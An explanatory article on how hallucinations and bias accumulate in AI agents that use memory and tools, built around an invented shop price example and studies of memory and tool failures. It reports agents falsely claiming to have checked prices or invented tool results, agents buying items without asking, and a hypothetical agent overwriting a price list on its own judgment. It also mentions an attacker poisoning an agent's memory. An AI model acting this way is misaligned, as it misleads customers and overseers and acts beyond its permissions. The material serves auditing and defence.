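# How hallucinations and bias build up in AI agents with memory, changing state and tools

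## Agents with memory, state and tools, and an example of a wrong price

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop. It reads information, chooses and takes an action, reads the result and repeats until the task is complete. The action may be a reply to a person or a request to outside software such as a search engine, a price database or an email system. Many agents also keep notes from one session to the next. OWASP's *Agentic AI* (2025), a security guide for people who build and defend such systems, lists planning, memory and tool use among an agent's core capabilities.

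These capabilities make an agent more useful than a chatbot that answers from its training alone, but they also add places where a mistake can enter or stay. A chatbot that misstates a price makes one error in one conversation, whereas an agent that saves the wrong price in its notes can repeat it to hundreds of customers through several channels, long after the original conversation.

### Once round the loop

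Suppose a customer of an online shop asks its chat assistant, which is an agent, on 27 February what an adapter costs. The software around the model first searches the shop's stored records for relevant information and copies any it finds into the text that the model will read. This step, called retrieval, finds no price. The model reasons that it needs one and sends a request, known as a tool call, to the shop's price tool, which returns "€39, offer ends 28 February". The assistant tells the customer €39. In the final step, the write, the assistant saves the record "the adapter costs €39" for later use.

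Du (2026), in *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents*, a survey of the field, puts the same cycle into two equations:

*a*ₜ = π(*x*ₜ, R(*M*ₜ, *x*ₜ), *g*ₜ)

*M*ₜ₊₁ = U(*M*ₜ, *x*ₜ, *a*ₜ, *o*ₜ, *r*ₜ)

In the first equation, the model π chooses an action *a* based on the input *x* (the customer's question), what the retrieval function R selects from the memory *M*, and the current goal *g*. In the second, the function U updates the memory using its previous contents, the input, the action, the feedback *o* from outside (here the tool's reply) and any signal *r* of success or failure. Because *M* appears in both equations, each action affects the memory the agent reads when it chooses the next one. Du concludes that one bad write can pollute the memory for many steps.

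### Where the information sits

Four things that everyday speech would lump together as "what the agent knows" behave quite differently when something goes wrong.

The model's weights, the numbers set during training, hold general knowledge, which *AI Meets Brain* (2025) calls parametric memory. The model can use this knowledge to explain what an adapter is and perhaps guess what one usually costs, but it could not have learned this shop's price on a given day from its training.

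The context is the text the model can read when it produces its next output: instructions, the conversation so far, retrieved records and tool results. It has a size limit, and a new session normally begins with a fresh context.

State is the agent's current record of the task, including what it has done, what it treats as true and what remains to be done. In the shop example, it might be "customer wants three adapters; price €39; delivery still to quote". State is often held in the context, so it is easily lost. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) points out that partial plans, working hypotheses and checkpoints disappear when the context resets or a process is interrupted, unless the system has saved them elsewhere. Some coding agents save them, along with drafts and the condition of the terminal, and can resume where they stopped.

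The memory store keeps records outside the model, and they remain after a session ends. The write on 27 February saved the adapter's price there, and any assistant with access to the store can retrieve it next week.

Builders have good reason to accept the risk that comes with a memory store. Du gives the example of a debugging assistant that, without one, retries on Monday the fix that crashed the software on Friday. Du also cites the MemoryArena benchmark, where replacing an agent's active memory with only a long context cut task completion from over 80% to roughly 45%. The tasks in that benchmark depended on one another across sessions, which strongly favoured agents with memory. Du warns in the same survey that stale or hallucinated recall can be worse than no recall.

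### Why models still hallucinate

A hallucination is a statement that a model presents as fact although it is false or unsupported by its sources. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the real date is in autumn.

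Their explanation starts with pretraining, the stage in which a model learns the patterns of a huge body of text. Producing valid statements is at least as hard as telling valid statements from invalid ones, since a model that could do the former could serve as a test for the latter. From this they derive a lower bound on the share of errors in what the model generates:

err ≥ 2 · err_IIV − |V|/|E| − δ

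Here err_IIV is the rate at which the same model, used as a classifier, misclassifies statements in a set that is half valid statements and half random errors. |V|/|E| is the ratio of valid to erroneous statements the model could make, and δ measures miscalibration, which tends to be small after pretraining. Birthdays are a bad case because they follow no pattern, so the classifier does poorly on any date it has not learned. Each person also has 364 wrong dates for one right one, so the ratio subtracts almost nothing from the bound. A related bound gives the rule of thumb that if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training text, the model should hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts.

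The bound applies to models that have only been pretrained. It does not make hallucination inevitable in a finished product, because a model that always replied "I don't know" would never state a falsehood. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) summarises a proof by Xu and colleagues of a stronger claim, that no language model can be free of hallucination across all inputs. But they define hallucination as any mismatch with the true answer, which seems to count a refusal as a failure too.

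The stages after pretraining probably matter more to someone choosing a model today. Kalai and colleagues observe that most tests give a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a model that always guesses will outscore an otherwise identical one that admits doubt. Developers optimise for such tests. Human feedback also discourages models from admitting doubt because, according to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), the people who rate answers during training often prefer confident, fluent ones to hedged ones.

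Recent measurements fit this account fairly well. When Artificial Analysis (2026), an independent tester, ran Claude Fable 5.1 on its test of factual recall in September, the model had the highest accuracy the company had recorded, 67.2%. But on the questions it did not get right, it gave an answer rather than declining 72.6% of the time, against 63.6% for its predecessor. On a revised and harder question set, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), Claude Fable 5.2 reaches 79% accuracy and a net score of 67, which implies about 12 wrong answers in every 100. Gemini 4 Carbon has the lowest hallucination rate, 4% of the questions it failed to answer correctly, and the small model LFM3-1.7B has the third lowest, 8%. Knowing many facts and declining to guess are evidently separate skills, and developers can train models to guess less.

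The errors that remain can be hard to spot. In a test of 17 models on programming questions, *Refusing the Impossible* (2026) found that the largest models made their fabrications look credible with version numbers and quotations from vendor manuals. Even the model with the lowest hallucination rate invented standard library functions for a task it could have solved without them.

### Bias needs many outputs to show

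Bias is a systematic lean in an agent's outputs, not justified by the facts of the case, for or against a group, a source or a kind of answer. A single output can be identified as a hallucination by checking the price list, but bias is a property of many outputs taken together. If the shop's assistant recommends the more expensive of two adapters to one customer, that does not show bias, since the more expensive one may suit that customer. If it does so for nine in ten customers whose needs the cheaper one would meet, it is biased, even if none of its recommendations contains a false statement.

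Hallucination and bias can also move in opposite directions as models improve. The journalist Vladimir Gubailovsky, in *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше*, reports on a Stanford study of how known weaknesses of language models change over the years. The newest models almost never invented references to non-existent papers, long a standard example of hallucination, but their tendency to agree with the user had grown. Agreement is often correct, so only a comparison across many cases, including ones where the user is wrong, can reveal this bias.

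### Hallucinations in agents

Most of the work on causes deals with a model that answers a question in one go. An agent works in more stages, and *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations* (Lin, Ning and colleagues, 2025) sorts an agent's errors by the stage at which they occur. In the paper's loop, which is close to the shop's, the agent reasons, executes an action, perceives the result, memorises it and updates its belief about the world. The agent needs that belief because it cannot see the world directly and has to act on tool replies and stored records. When several agents work together, communication adds another stage. The shop cases in the table are invented.

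| Type of hallucination | What goes wrong | A case in the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | The agent makes a plausible plan that is illogical or unsupported | It treats a question about the price as an order |
| Execution | It picks an unsuitable or non-existent tool, or supplies wrong details, and assumes success | It reports a price check that never ran |
| Perception | Its observation departs from what is really there | It reads €49 on a photographed price list as €19 |
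| Memorisation | It retrieves or alters records wrongly, or trusts them without checking | It quotes a price from an expired record |
| Communication | Agents pass on inaccurate or fabricated information | The chat assistant gives the email assistant a price it made up |

Lin and colleagues trace these five types to eighteen causes, four of which concern memory: flawed initial contents, poor retrieval, wrong priorities when the agent forgets or merges records, and inaccurate writes to memory. They also argue that hallucinations spread further in agents than in chatbots, because an error at an intermediate step can accumulate through later steps, and that they do more damage, because agents take actions.

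The scheme is useful for finding where errors might arise, but less useful for assigning each error to a single stage, since one wrong answer can pass through several. Its general definition also describes agent hallucinations as arising within the agent's own processes, which does not easily fit a record that was true when the agent wrote it and became false because the world changed.

### The adapter after 1 March

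The shop's offer ends on 28 February, and from 1 March the price tool would return €49. The chat, email and quotation assistants all read the same memory store, from which they retrieve "the adapter costs €39". Because a price is already in the context, the model doesn't call the price tool, and all three assistants keep quoting €39.

The wrong price also leads to a wrong delivery charge, because delivery is free on orders from €120. A customer who wants three adapters gets a quotation for €117 plus delivery. At the real price, the order comes to €147 and delivery is free. The assistant makes both errors even though its arithmetic is correct.

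Finding the step that caused the failure is frustrating and takes a separate search. The price tool was right on 27 February and would be right again in March. The memory store returned exactly what it held, and the answer matched that record, but the customer was still misled. The write to memory is an obvious candidate because it dropped the end date, but the assistants could also have checked the old price before quoting it.

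Whether "€39" is a hallucination depends on what we check it against. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) defines an output as hallucinated if at least one claim in it is false according to a stated reference world, together with a rule for settling conflicts between sources. In the paper's example, a model has just read a passage that places Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street. Asked where Holmes lives, it replies that he is fictional and has no real address. A researcher who studies summaries would mark that answer wrong because it contradicts the passage, while one who studies factual questions might mark it right.

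On 2 March, the answer "€39" for the adapter is true if the reference world is the memory store, but false if it is the shop's current price list, with the rule that a live price overrides a stored one. A test that only compares answers with retrieved records will therefore pass all three assistants. Liu and colleagues advise developers to state whether their reference is an internal database, retrieved documents or the live environment. For prices, customers clearly need the live one. Liu and colleagues also distinguish planning errors from hallucinations. An assistant that had the right price but sent the quotation before checking the stock would have made a planning error, because its information was correct but it acted badly on it.

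The wrong price in this example came from a record that was correct when stored but had since expired, not from tampering. OWASP describes a deliberate version, in which an attacker keeps repeating a false pricing rule to an AI travel agent until its memory registers chartered flights as free. The stored error may look much the same in both cases, but defending against an attacker is a different problem from detecting an expired record.

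An assistant with no memory store would have had to call the price tool again in March, and would have received €49. It could still go wrong, for instance by skipping the call and inventing a figure, but that figure would disappear with the conversation and the next customer would get a fresh attempt. Differences between fresh attempts can also reveal guessing, as with the three birthdays that DeepSeek-V3 gave, and Kalai and colleagues note that researchers use such inconsistency to detect hallucinations. But if a suspicious customer asked the shop's chat, email and quotation assistants for the price, all three would answer €39. Their agreement would not be evidence that the price is right, because all three answers come from the same record.

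## Checking what gets written to memory

An auditor checking a price that three assistants copy from one record has to trace that record to its source. The adapter's price came from a single reply from the price tool. More often, records come from a language model that reads a long conversation, picks out what seems worth keeping and rewrites it as a few short statements. The memory software then merges these with older records and occasionally summarises or deletes some. Each step has its own typical errors.

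### Errors at each step of a write

Extraction, the step that turns a conversation into records, can store something nobody said or the opposite of what the user meant. In one example from *HaluMem* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2026), a user has become fascinated by parrots and is reconsidering an old dislike of them, but the system stores "dislikes parrots". In another, the assistant wrongly recalls a friend's name as Mark, the user replies about Joseph, and the system stores Mark.

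Extraction can also lose the source of a claim. Suppose a customer tells the shop's assistant that a friend paid €35 for the adapter, and the assistant stores "the adapter costs €35". Zhan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Memory Becomes Authority*, measured this kind of error with 350 pairs of conversations. Both conversations in a pair contained the same claim. The user stated it in one, and in the other it came from elsewhere, such as a tool result or a suggestion the user never took up. They combined seven sets of instructions for writing to memory, most adapted from widely used memory systems, with seven models.

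In 48 of the 49 combinations, the writer gave at least some outside claims more authority than their source allowed, for instance by recording an assistant's suggestion as the user's decision. The other combination stored no outside claims. On average, the writers upgraded 17.8% of outside claims, kept 8.2% with their source intact and left out 74.0%, so they upgraded about two-thirds of the claims they stored. When the researchers required the writer to keep the claim, upgrades rose to 55.8%. Also telling it to preserve the speaker and any uncertainty cut upgrades to 9.9%, with almost no loss of stored claims.

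Zhan and colleagues' scoring ranks what the user says above what a tool returns. This makes sense for a home address, but for a price the shop would want the tool ranked higher. An auditor therefore has to decide in advance which source takes priority for each kind of fact.

Merging can join two true facts into a false one. Liu and Zhao (2026), in *Memory Is a Derivation*, found an example in a public set of test conversations. Tim mentions learning the violin and, in a different exchange, having played the piano for about four months. In the stored record, Tim has been learning the violin for about four months. Merging can also miss an update, leaving an old job title in the record after a promotion.

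Records lose detail when a model merges them repeatedly. Liu and Zhao followed records through several rounds of rewriting by the model Gemma. The share of records with altered timing rose from 8.4% after extraction to 69.7% by the fourth round. The share with a changed status, such as a plan recorded as already completed, rose from 15.8% to 78.1%. The mix of records also changed between rounds, so rewriting may not explain the whole increase.

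In *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) kept the material fixed and varied how the model drew lessons from it. They took 19 puzzles that GPT-5.4 could solve without any memory, gave it the correct solutions, and had it revise a set of written lessons after each puzzle. After ten rounds, it solved only about half of the same puzzles. When it drew its lessons from all the solutions together, it still solved all 19. One cause the researchers identify is that rewriting removes the conditions under which a lesson applies. In a related test, a newer model, GPT-5.5, managed its own memory, and its accuracy rose from 78% to 80% before falling to 68% after 400 steps. These were lessons about puzzles rather than facts about customers, but the problem with the adapter also came from a lost condition.

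Summarising does similar damage. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports a test in which programs that condensed an agent's working context kept, on average, only 17% of the user's constraints. On a coding benchmark, replacing old tool results with placeholders worked as well as summarising them, which suggests the harm comes from rewriting rather than shortening. An agent that writes a record from such a summary can't restore the constraints the summary dropped.

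Deletion can remove too little or too much. If an old value survives beside a new one, the store contradicts itself, and memory systems are poor at detecting this. In *Accurate and Efficient Long-Term Memory for LLM Agents*, Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2026) planted 50 errors in clinical guidelines on high blood pressure. Six established systems detected 2% to 14% of them, while the researchers' own system, MOSAIC, detected 66%. Deleting too much is harder to audit, because a missing record leaves nothing in the store to inspect.

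### How HaluMem tests memory systems

Most tests of memory count right answers to questions asked at the end, so they don't show which step failed. HaluMem checks each step separately. Chen, Niu and colleagues invented its users so that they would know what a perfect system would have stored after every conversation.

They built the dialogues in six stages, largely with language models. They gave each imaginary user a profile, with a fixed background, current circumstances and a few preferences, and then planned how that person's career, health and tastes would change. They turned the plan into a dated sequence of events. For each event, they wrote a summary of a conversation and a list of "memory points", the facts that a system should store. They then wrote the full dialogues and inserted distractors, which are false but plausible statements that the assistant makes and the user neither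 confirms nor denies. Finally, they wrote questions, each with an answer and the memory points that support it.

The standard version, HaluMem-Medium, has 20 users, about 30,000 rounds of dialogue, 14,948 memory points and 3,467 questions. Human annotators checked 700 of its sessions, over half the total, and judged 95.7% of the items correct. HaluMem-Long adds unrelated questions and answers to each user's history until it reaches about a million tokens (the word fragments that models process).

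The extraction test compares the records a system has just stored with the memory points for that session. It measures recall (the share of memory points stored), accuracy (the share of stored records that are factual, with credit for partly correct ones) and false memory resistance:

false memory resistance = distractors the system ignored / all distractors

For each fact that should have changed, the updating test classifies the system's update as correct, wrong or missing. In the answering test, the system retrieves 20 records for each question and GPT-4o writes an answer from them. GPT-4o also scores all three tests.

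These are the results on HaluMem-Medium, in per cent:

| System | Recall | Accuracy of records | False memory resistance | Updates correct | Updates missed | Answers correct | Answers hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mem0 | 42.9 | 60.9 | 56.8 | 25.5 | 74.0 | 53.0 | 19.2 |
| Mem0-Graph | 43.3 | 61.9 | 55.7 | 24.5 | 75.2 | 54.7 | 19.3 |
| Memobase | 14.6 | 32.3 | 80.8 | 5.2 | 94.3 | 35.3 | 30.0 |
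| MemOS | 74.1 | 59.6 | 44.9 | 62.1 | 37.5 | 67.2 | 15.2 |
| Supermemory | 41.5 | 60.8 | 51.8 | 16.4 | 82.5 | 54.1 | 22.2 |
| Zep | – | – | – | 47.3 | 52.3 | 55.5 | 21.9 |

Extraction accuracy was below 62% for every system except Zep, whose extraction the researchers could not test because it has no function for listing the records from a given session. Five of the six systems missed more than half the updates, and none answered as many as 70% of the questions correctly. On HaluMem-Long, no system's extraction accuracy exceeded 46.0%, and Mem0 stored only 3.2% of the memory points.

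Among records that corresponded to a memory point, 86% to 92% of the content was correct, so much of the inaccuracy came from extra records that matched no memory point. An accuracy of 60% therefore does not mean that a system invented 40% of its records. The missed updates largely result from poor extraction, because a system cannot revise a fact it never stored. This also makes the low rate of wrong updates, under 2% everywhere, less reassuring.

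False memory resistance scores need the same caution, because a system that stored nothing would score 100%. Memobase has the best score in the table on this measure, but by far the worst recall.

The company MemTensor develops MemOS, which has the best recall, updating and answers in the table. Six of HaluMem's nine authors work at MemTensor, and seven co-wrote the paper that introduced MemOS. They published its weak results too, including the lowest false memory resistance on HaluMem-Medium, and released their code and data. But they chose the settings for their competitors' products, so I would trust the ranking less than the general finding that memory systems miss a lot.

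MOSAIC has since exceeded some of the best 2025 scores. It reaches 72% extraction accuracy on HaluMem-Medium, though only 37% on HaluMem-Long, and answers 73% of the questions correctly on Medium and 71% on Long. Zhao and colleagues copied the other systems' scores from the HaluMem paper, so their work does not confirm the original ranking. Updating remains difficult for some newer systems. *TRUSTMEM* (2026) describes one that missed 48.6% of updates even though its developers trained it specifically to merge records reliably.

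### Do bad records lead to worse answers?

Chen, Niu and colleagues conclude that errors accumulate and grow as they pass from extraction through updating to the answer. Their evidence is that systems which store and update more facts correctly also tend to answer better. But this is an association across six products that also differ in how they search their records and present them to the model. The same association would appear if errors passed through to the answers without growing. For MemOS, about 40% of the records were inaccurate and 15% of the answers were hallucinated. These percentages aren't directly comparable, because many records never bear on any question, but they give little sign that errors grew.

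Results from a later MemTensor system complicate the claim further. *MemReader* (Kang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports extraction accuracy of 91–96% on HaluMem-Medium and 83–95% of updates correct, far better than MemOS. Yet about 28% of the answers were hallucinated, almost twice the MemOS rate, possibly because the answering model was GPT-4.1-mini instead of GPT-4o.

Comparing versions of MemReader with each other avoids that problem. The smallest version made 82.7% of updates correctly and answered 59.5% of questions correctly. The largest, after its final round of training, made 94.6% of updates correctly but answered only 57.0% of questions correctly. One possible reason the better updates didn't improve the answers is that all versions stored most of the distractors, ignoring only 18–34%. Kang and colleagues' results table marks a low score on this measure as good, whereas HaluMem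 counts a high score as good, so a reader could easily miss the weakness.

Liu and Zhao provide better evidence of cause and effect, because they changed one record and kept everything else the same. Replacing a correct record with a distorted one raised the failure rate by 84 to 93 percentage points across three models. Removing the record raised the failure rate by 93 to 99.5 points on questions that needed the record. Liu and Zhao chose questions that depended on the altered record, so these figures don't measure how often bad records spoil answers in normal use. The results show that a model will usually repeat what a bad record contains, but not that one error turns into several.

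### Proposals stored as agreements

HaluMem's distractors are false statements about the user, whereas a suggestion from the assistant may or may not become an arrangement, depending on the user's reply. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) wrote 160 scenarios for *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* in which an assistant proposes a standing arrangement, such as accepting every invitation when the user's calendar is free. In one version the user agrees, and in another the user ignores the proposal and asks how to get grass stains out of jeans.

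The researchers replayed these conversations, spread over 18 sessions, through two complete personal agents, Hermes and OpenJarvis, then audited the memory stores. Of the ignored proposals the agents stored, 86–100% appeared as confirmed information or facts about the user.

That range covers only stored proposals. Hermes stored 65% of the ignored proposals with the model Qwen and 22% with DeepSeek, while OpenJarvis stored 41% and 29%. Multiplying these storage rates by the matching rates from that range shows that between 19% and 63% of all ignored proposals ended up as apparent facts, depending on the agent and model. This is lower than the headline figure but still a serious fault in software that can send messages and spend money.

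When a user had accepted a proposal only for certain people or situations, OpenJarvis preserved the restriction in just 4–11% of the arrangements it stored. After a user had changed an arrangement, Hermes still held the old version in 27–47% of cases.

In a related experiment with the memory system LangMem, an assistant suggested audiobooks read by their authors rather than by celebrities, and the user replied by asking when a passport expired. LangMem stored a preference for author-narrated audiobooks, along with an example of a choice the user had never made. Later, all four tested models bought an audiobook based on that preference without asking the user.

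These conversations were artificial, and a language model did most of the auditing. Real conversations may be harder to judge. Chen, Chen and colleagues also examined 395 proposals in a public collection of chats and found that users explicitly accepted only 7% of them. For 41%, the user carried on in a way that implied agreement, and for 24%, the user did not take up the proposal. A writer that has to label each proposal as accepted or rejected will often have to guess. It can avoid this by storing who made the proposal, how the user responded, where any agreement applies and which passage shows it.

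### Why automatic checks miss bad records

An auditor can ask a second model whether each memory record follows from the conversation, but this check can be unreliable.

Liu and Zhao examined 400 unedited records, half of them from HaluMem's dialogues. The writer's citations were not enough to support 42.5% of the records in one half and 51.0% in the other. Liu and Zhao then searched the rest of the conversation up to the moment of writing and found support for about 60% of these records, so a check limited to the citations would have rejected many records that the conversation supported. After the search, 17% and 21% of the records in the two halves, respectively, remained unsupported. Those records are not necessarily false, and a search can miss the relevant passage.

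It would also have passed some bad records. The record about Tim and the violin appeared consistent with its own citations, and only the wider search revealed the mistake. Another record described a user as already building a sports academy with the support of friends, when the user had supportive friends and only hoped to found an academy.

The researchers next asked three models to decide which records to admit. The models admitted 59–90% of the unsupported records, depending on the model and method. This seems to happen because the separate pieces look plausible together. In a controlled test on one model, verifiers accepted 65–88% of invalid records when the source contained related facts that did not establish the claim. When the researchers replaced those facts with irrelevant text of the same length, the verifiers accepted only 0–10%.

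The verifiers also rejected valid records. When Gemma saw only the citations, it rejected 42% of the valid records whose support lay elsewhere in the conversation. In a more thorough check of valid records, the verifiers also had to confirm four extra true statements. Gemma's acceptance rate fell from 93% to 3% and Llama's from 97% to 36%, while Qwen's barely changed. A stricter check can therefore keep most correct information out of memory while appearing to make the memory safer.

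Liu and Zhao's own labelling method was more dependable. They split each record into claims and asked simple questions about each one, rather than asking for a single verdict. The questions were whether the claim is clear enough to be true or false, whether any passage establishes it, and whether any passage refutes it. Two model instances answered independently, and a third resolved disagreements without being told which instance had given which answer. Human reviewers agreed with the resulting labels on 96% of a sample.

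### An audit of stored records

The same approach works on a small scale with a person doing the reading:

1. Draw a random sample of recent records. Take a separate sample of those that could do most harm, such as prices and permissions, and report its error rate separately.
2. Read each record before looking at its source, and split it into claims. Include dates, qualifications and any link between facts, such as "because".
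3. Find the source passage. Start with the citation, if there is one, and then search everything earlier than the write. Do not accept another memory record as evidence, since it may contain the same error. If the search is inconclusive, mark the record unresolved.
4. Score four things separately: whether the source supports the claim, whether its conditions survived, whether its dates survived, and whether the record shows who or what supplied the information.
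5. Take a few conversations and work in the other direction. List what the agent should have stored, then look for it. A sample of existing records can never reveal a missing one.

A modest sample is enough to find a serious problem, though not to measure it precisely. If 20 records in a random sample of 100 have a defect, the true rate probably lies between 13% and 29%.

These are the four scores for the adapter record, checked against the price tool's reply of 27 February:

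| Check | In the source | In the record | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support | A price of €39 | A price of €39 | Pass, for 27 February |
| Conditions | The price is a special offer | No mention of an offer | Fail |
| Date | The offer ends on 28 February | No end date, and no date for the price check | Fail |
| Speaker | The price tool | No source | Fail |

A single accuracy score would have hidden three of these four results. The record would pass all four checks if it read "price tool, 27 February: adapter €39, special offer until 28 February". An assistant that retrieved this version in March could see that the offer had ended and call the price tool again.

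With this audit, the shop could have found the fault on the day the record was written, before any customer received a wrong quotation. Comparing the record with the live price that day would have revealed nothing, because both were €39. The audit cannot, however, detect a price that changes later without notice.

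## Checking what tools return and how the agent uses it

The audit of the adapter record assumed the price tool's reply was correct. The tool was right on 27 February, but tools sometimes return old, incomplete or wrong data, and agents can misuse correct data. To tell these cases apart, an auditor needs the log, which is the software's record of every request the agent sent, every reply it received and every answer it gave.

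### Five faults in a log

On 2 March the adapter costs €49, and a customer asks for the price. These invented log entries all end in a wrong answer:

| Fault | Request | Reply | Answer to the customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tool returns a wrong or cached value | Price of adapter | Status OK, €39 | "€39" |
| The tool fails without an error message | Price of adapter | Status OK, price field empty | "€45" |
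| The agent sends the wrong request | Price of adapter cable | Status OK, €12 | "€12" |
| The agent misreads a correct result | Price of adapter | Status OK, "€49, previously €39" | "€39" |
| The agent answers without calling the tool | None | None | "I've just checked, it's €39" |

An auditor can check that a request exists, that it matches the customer's question, that the reply contains a price, and that the answer repeats this price correctly. The first check would catch the three assistants that kept quoting €39 in March, because they had skipped the call. Together, the checks catch every fault in the table except the cached price, where the whole log is consistent. To find that fault, the auditor needs a second source, such as the shop's own price list, or a reply that shows when the tool last updated the price.

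The log has to come from the software, because an agent's own account of its work can be false. *AgentAbstain* (2026), a test of whether agents know when not to act, includes a case in which a model invented results without calling any tool. In another, Gemini 3 Flash claimed to have reviewed an application and found no payment schedule. It had called a substitute tool that returns a different kind of data, so a check that only looked for a tool call would have missed the false claim.

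Silent failures often involve incomplete data rather than an empty field. *Silent Failures in Agent-Tool Interaction* (2026), an audit of the tool collection ToolUniverse, gives the example of a tool that returns the first 1,000 of 10,000 records, which the agent then reports as "the records". A tool can also return a plausible value for the wrong item. In an example from *When Tools Silently Lie* (2026), an agent asks which store had the highest revenue, and the tool returns a reasonable amount but names the wrong store. Checking that the amount falls within a normal range would miss this error. If the shop's price tool returns the product code along with the price, software can check that the code matches the request.

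### How often agents notice a planted error

To test whether agents notice faulty tool results, researchers plant faults in otherwise working tools. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) tested six models on 24 multi-step tasks, such as booking travel and managing files. Most of the 1,920 trials included one planted fault. In some, the tool returned an error message. In others, it returned a correctly formatted result with the wrong content, such as a number shifted by 20–60%. A judge model, which was not told whether a trial contained a fault, assessed whether the agent's next response treated the result as a problem.

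Agents reported a problem in 91.3% of trials with an error message and 58.8% of trials with a wrong value. They also reported a problem in 26.8% of trials where the call had succeeded, so some of the reports in the wrong-value trials were probably false alarms that happened to coincide with a real fault. Models that reason at length before answering detected faults less often than other models from the same family, by 9.3 percentage points on average.

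Noticing an error in a tool's output only helps if the agent changes its answer as a result. Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) measured how often planted errors reached the final answer in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*. They gave 14 models a web search tool, a second model that summarised documents, and a tool that ran code. They then altered what each tool returned. In one search example, the results named the former chancellor Olaf Scholz as Germany's current chancellor. On average, the models adopted the false content in 68.0% of search cases, 40.1% of summaries and 35.5% of calculations.

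Adopting a search result is often sensible, because an agent searches for things it doesn't know. So Yang and colleagues looked separately at questions that each model had answered correctly without tools. On these questions, the wrong result still replaced the right answer in 56.4% of search cases and 33.5% of calculations. In a smaller search test, four stronger models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4, adopted about half the false results and abandoned 33–40% of the answers they had got right without tools.

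When two Qwen models adopted a wrong calculation, their reasoning mentioned a conflict in 88–96% of cases and the correct value in 64–73%. Yet across all 14 models, only 4.2% of the answers that adopted false search results or calculations warned the user. The source of a wrong calculation also seems to matter. Six models adopted 40.2% of wrong calculations when they came from the code tool, but only 1.8% when the user supplied the same ones. The two conditions differed in other ways, including whether the model had access to the tool, so trust in tools may not fully explain the gap.

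Incomplete data is particularly likely to lead agents to present wrong answers as fact. Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, tested four agents on 30 tasks with real files, databases and a local web server, and introduced nine types of fault. In 17.3% of the 2,100 runs, the agent stated a wrong or unsupported answer as fact. The rate ranged from 5.5% for DeepSeek-V4 to 25.9% for the small model Llama-3.1-8B. When the tool returned only part of the data, the rate was 38.3%. One agent received half of the rows and reported their sum, $32,000, as the total revenue, when the correct total was $48,750. But when the system denied access to a file, the agent admitted that it had no answer in 78.1% of runs.

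The 38.3% figure is probably too low for data that is really incomplete. In more than a quarter of the runs where this fault fired, it changed nothing, for instance because the reply already had only one row.

Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026), in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, removed the usable data altogether. Every tool reply in their test was useless, so the only honest response was to report the failure. They counted a response as dishonest if it stated a value without warning or gave a false reason for refusing, such as a policy that did not exist. With a typical set of instructions for a deployed agent, Gemini 2.5 Flash never responded dishonestly when the reply reported an error. When the reply was marked as successful, the rate depended on what was wrong with it:

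| Content of a reply marked as successful | Dishonest responses |
|---|---|
| Value replaced by "[REDACTED]" | 45.3% |
| Value corrupted | 23.3% |
| Value out of date or unavailable | 18.6% |
| Required field missing | 14.0% |
| Empty result | 8.1% |
| Reply cut off before the value | 3.5% |

The top two rows need some caution because an agent counts as dishonest if it repeats a garbled value as its answer, even though a customer would spot the error at once. The 18.6% for out-of-date values is more worrying for a shop because an old price looks the same as a current one.

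Instructions help with some faults more than others. Sethi and colleagues added one sentence requiring the model to declare, before answering, whether retrieval had succeeded, and the overall rate of dishonest responses fell from 14.10% to 0.87%. But every tool reply in that test lacked a usable value. Yang and colleagues tested plausible planted values and found that an instruction to verify conflicting results cut adoption only from 75.4% to 70.0% for search and from 40.2% to 30.4% for calculations. Kraishan tested an instruction to check each result on only one pair of models and found no measurable effect.

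Kaynar and colleagues had a second, stronger model monitor the agent and combined this with checks in ordinary code. Wrong or unsupported answers fell from 17.3% to 10.8% of runs. One of the code checks recalculates totals from the rows the tool returned. This catches bad arithmetic, but it would accept the $32,000 total because that is the correct sum of the rows that arrived.

### Wrong requests and skipped calls

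A tool can also work correctly but return the wrong information because the agent made the wrong request. *More Vulnerable than You Think* (2025) tests whether agents can recover after choosing the wrong tool, leaving a parameter empty, misnaming a parameter or giving it the wrong value. A wrong value is likely to be the hardest of these errors to spot. A price tool will normally return an error if a parameter name is misspelt, but if the agent asks for the cable instead of the adapter, the tool returns the correct price for the cable. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) isolates this kind of error by putting a wrong but valid value in a request and comparing the run with one of the same task without the error.

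Agents may also look things up less when doing so is expensive. *AI shopping agents missed better unit prices* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports on a working paper by Davood Wadi and Yu Ma of McGill University, who tested eight models in a simulated shop. The models were less likely to choose the lowest unit price when they had a vague instruction and inspecting product details carried an artificial cost. A business that limits tool calls to save money should therefore check whether its agent has started to skip important ones.

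### When an agent reads back its own actions

An agent's tools may also return data that its own earlier actions have changed, such as a price it set, an order it placed or a record it edited.

Suppose the shop's assistant has permission to edit the price list. It sees €49 on the list and €39 in its memory, decides that the list is wrong and changes it to €39. The price tool still works, but it now returns €39. Customers pay that price, so the shop loses €10 on every adapter. Comparing the stored record with the live price would have shown that the record was stale the day before, but now the two match.

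Two more equations, added to Du's, describe this loop:

*W*ₜ₊₁ = F(*W*ₜ, *a*ₜ)

*o*ₜ₊₁ = T(*W*ₜ₊₁, *a*ₜ₊₁)

Here *W* is the part of the outside world that the tools can read, such as the price list. F describes how the agent's action *a* changes *W*, and T is what a tool returns at the next step. The feedback *o* can therefore contain the agent's own earlier action. If it does, agreement between the tool and the agent's memory isn't evidence that either is right.

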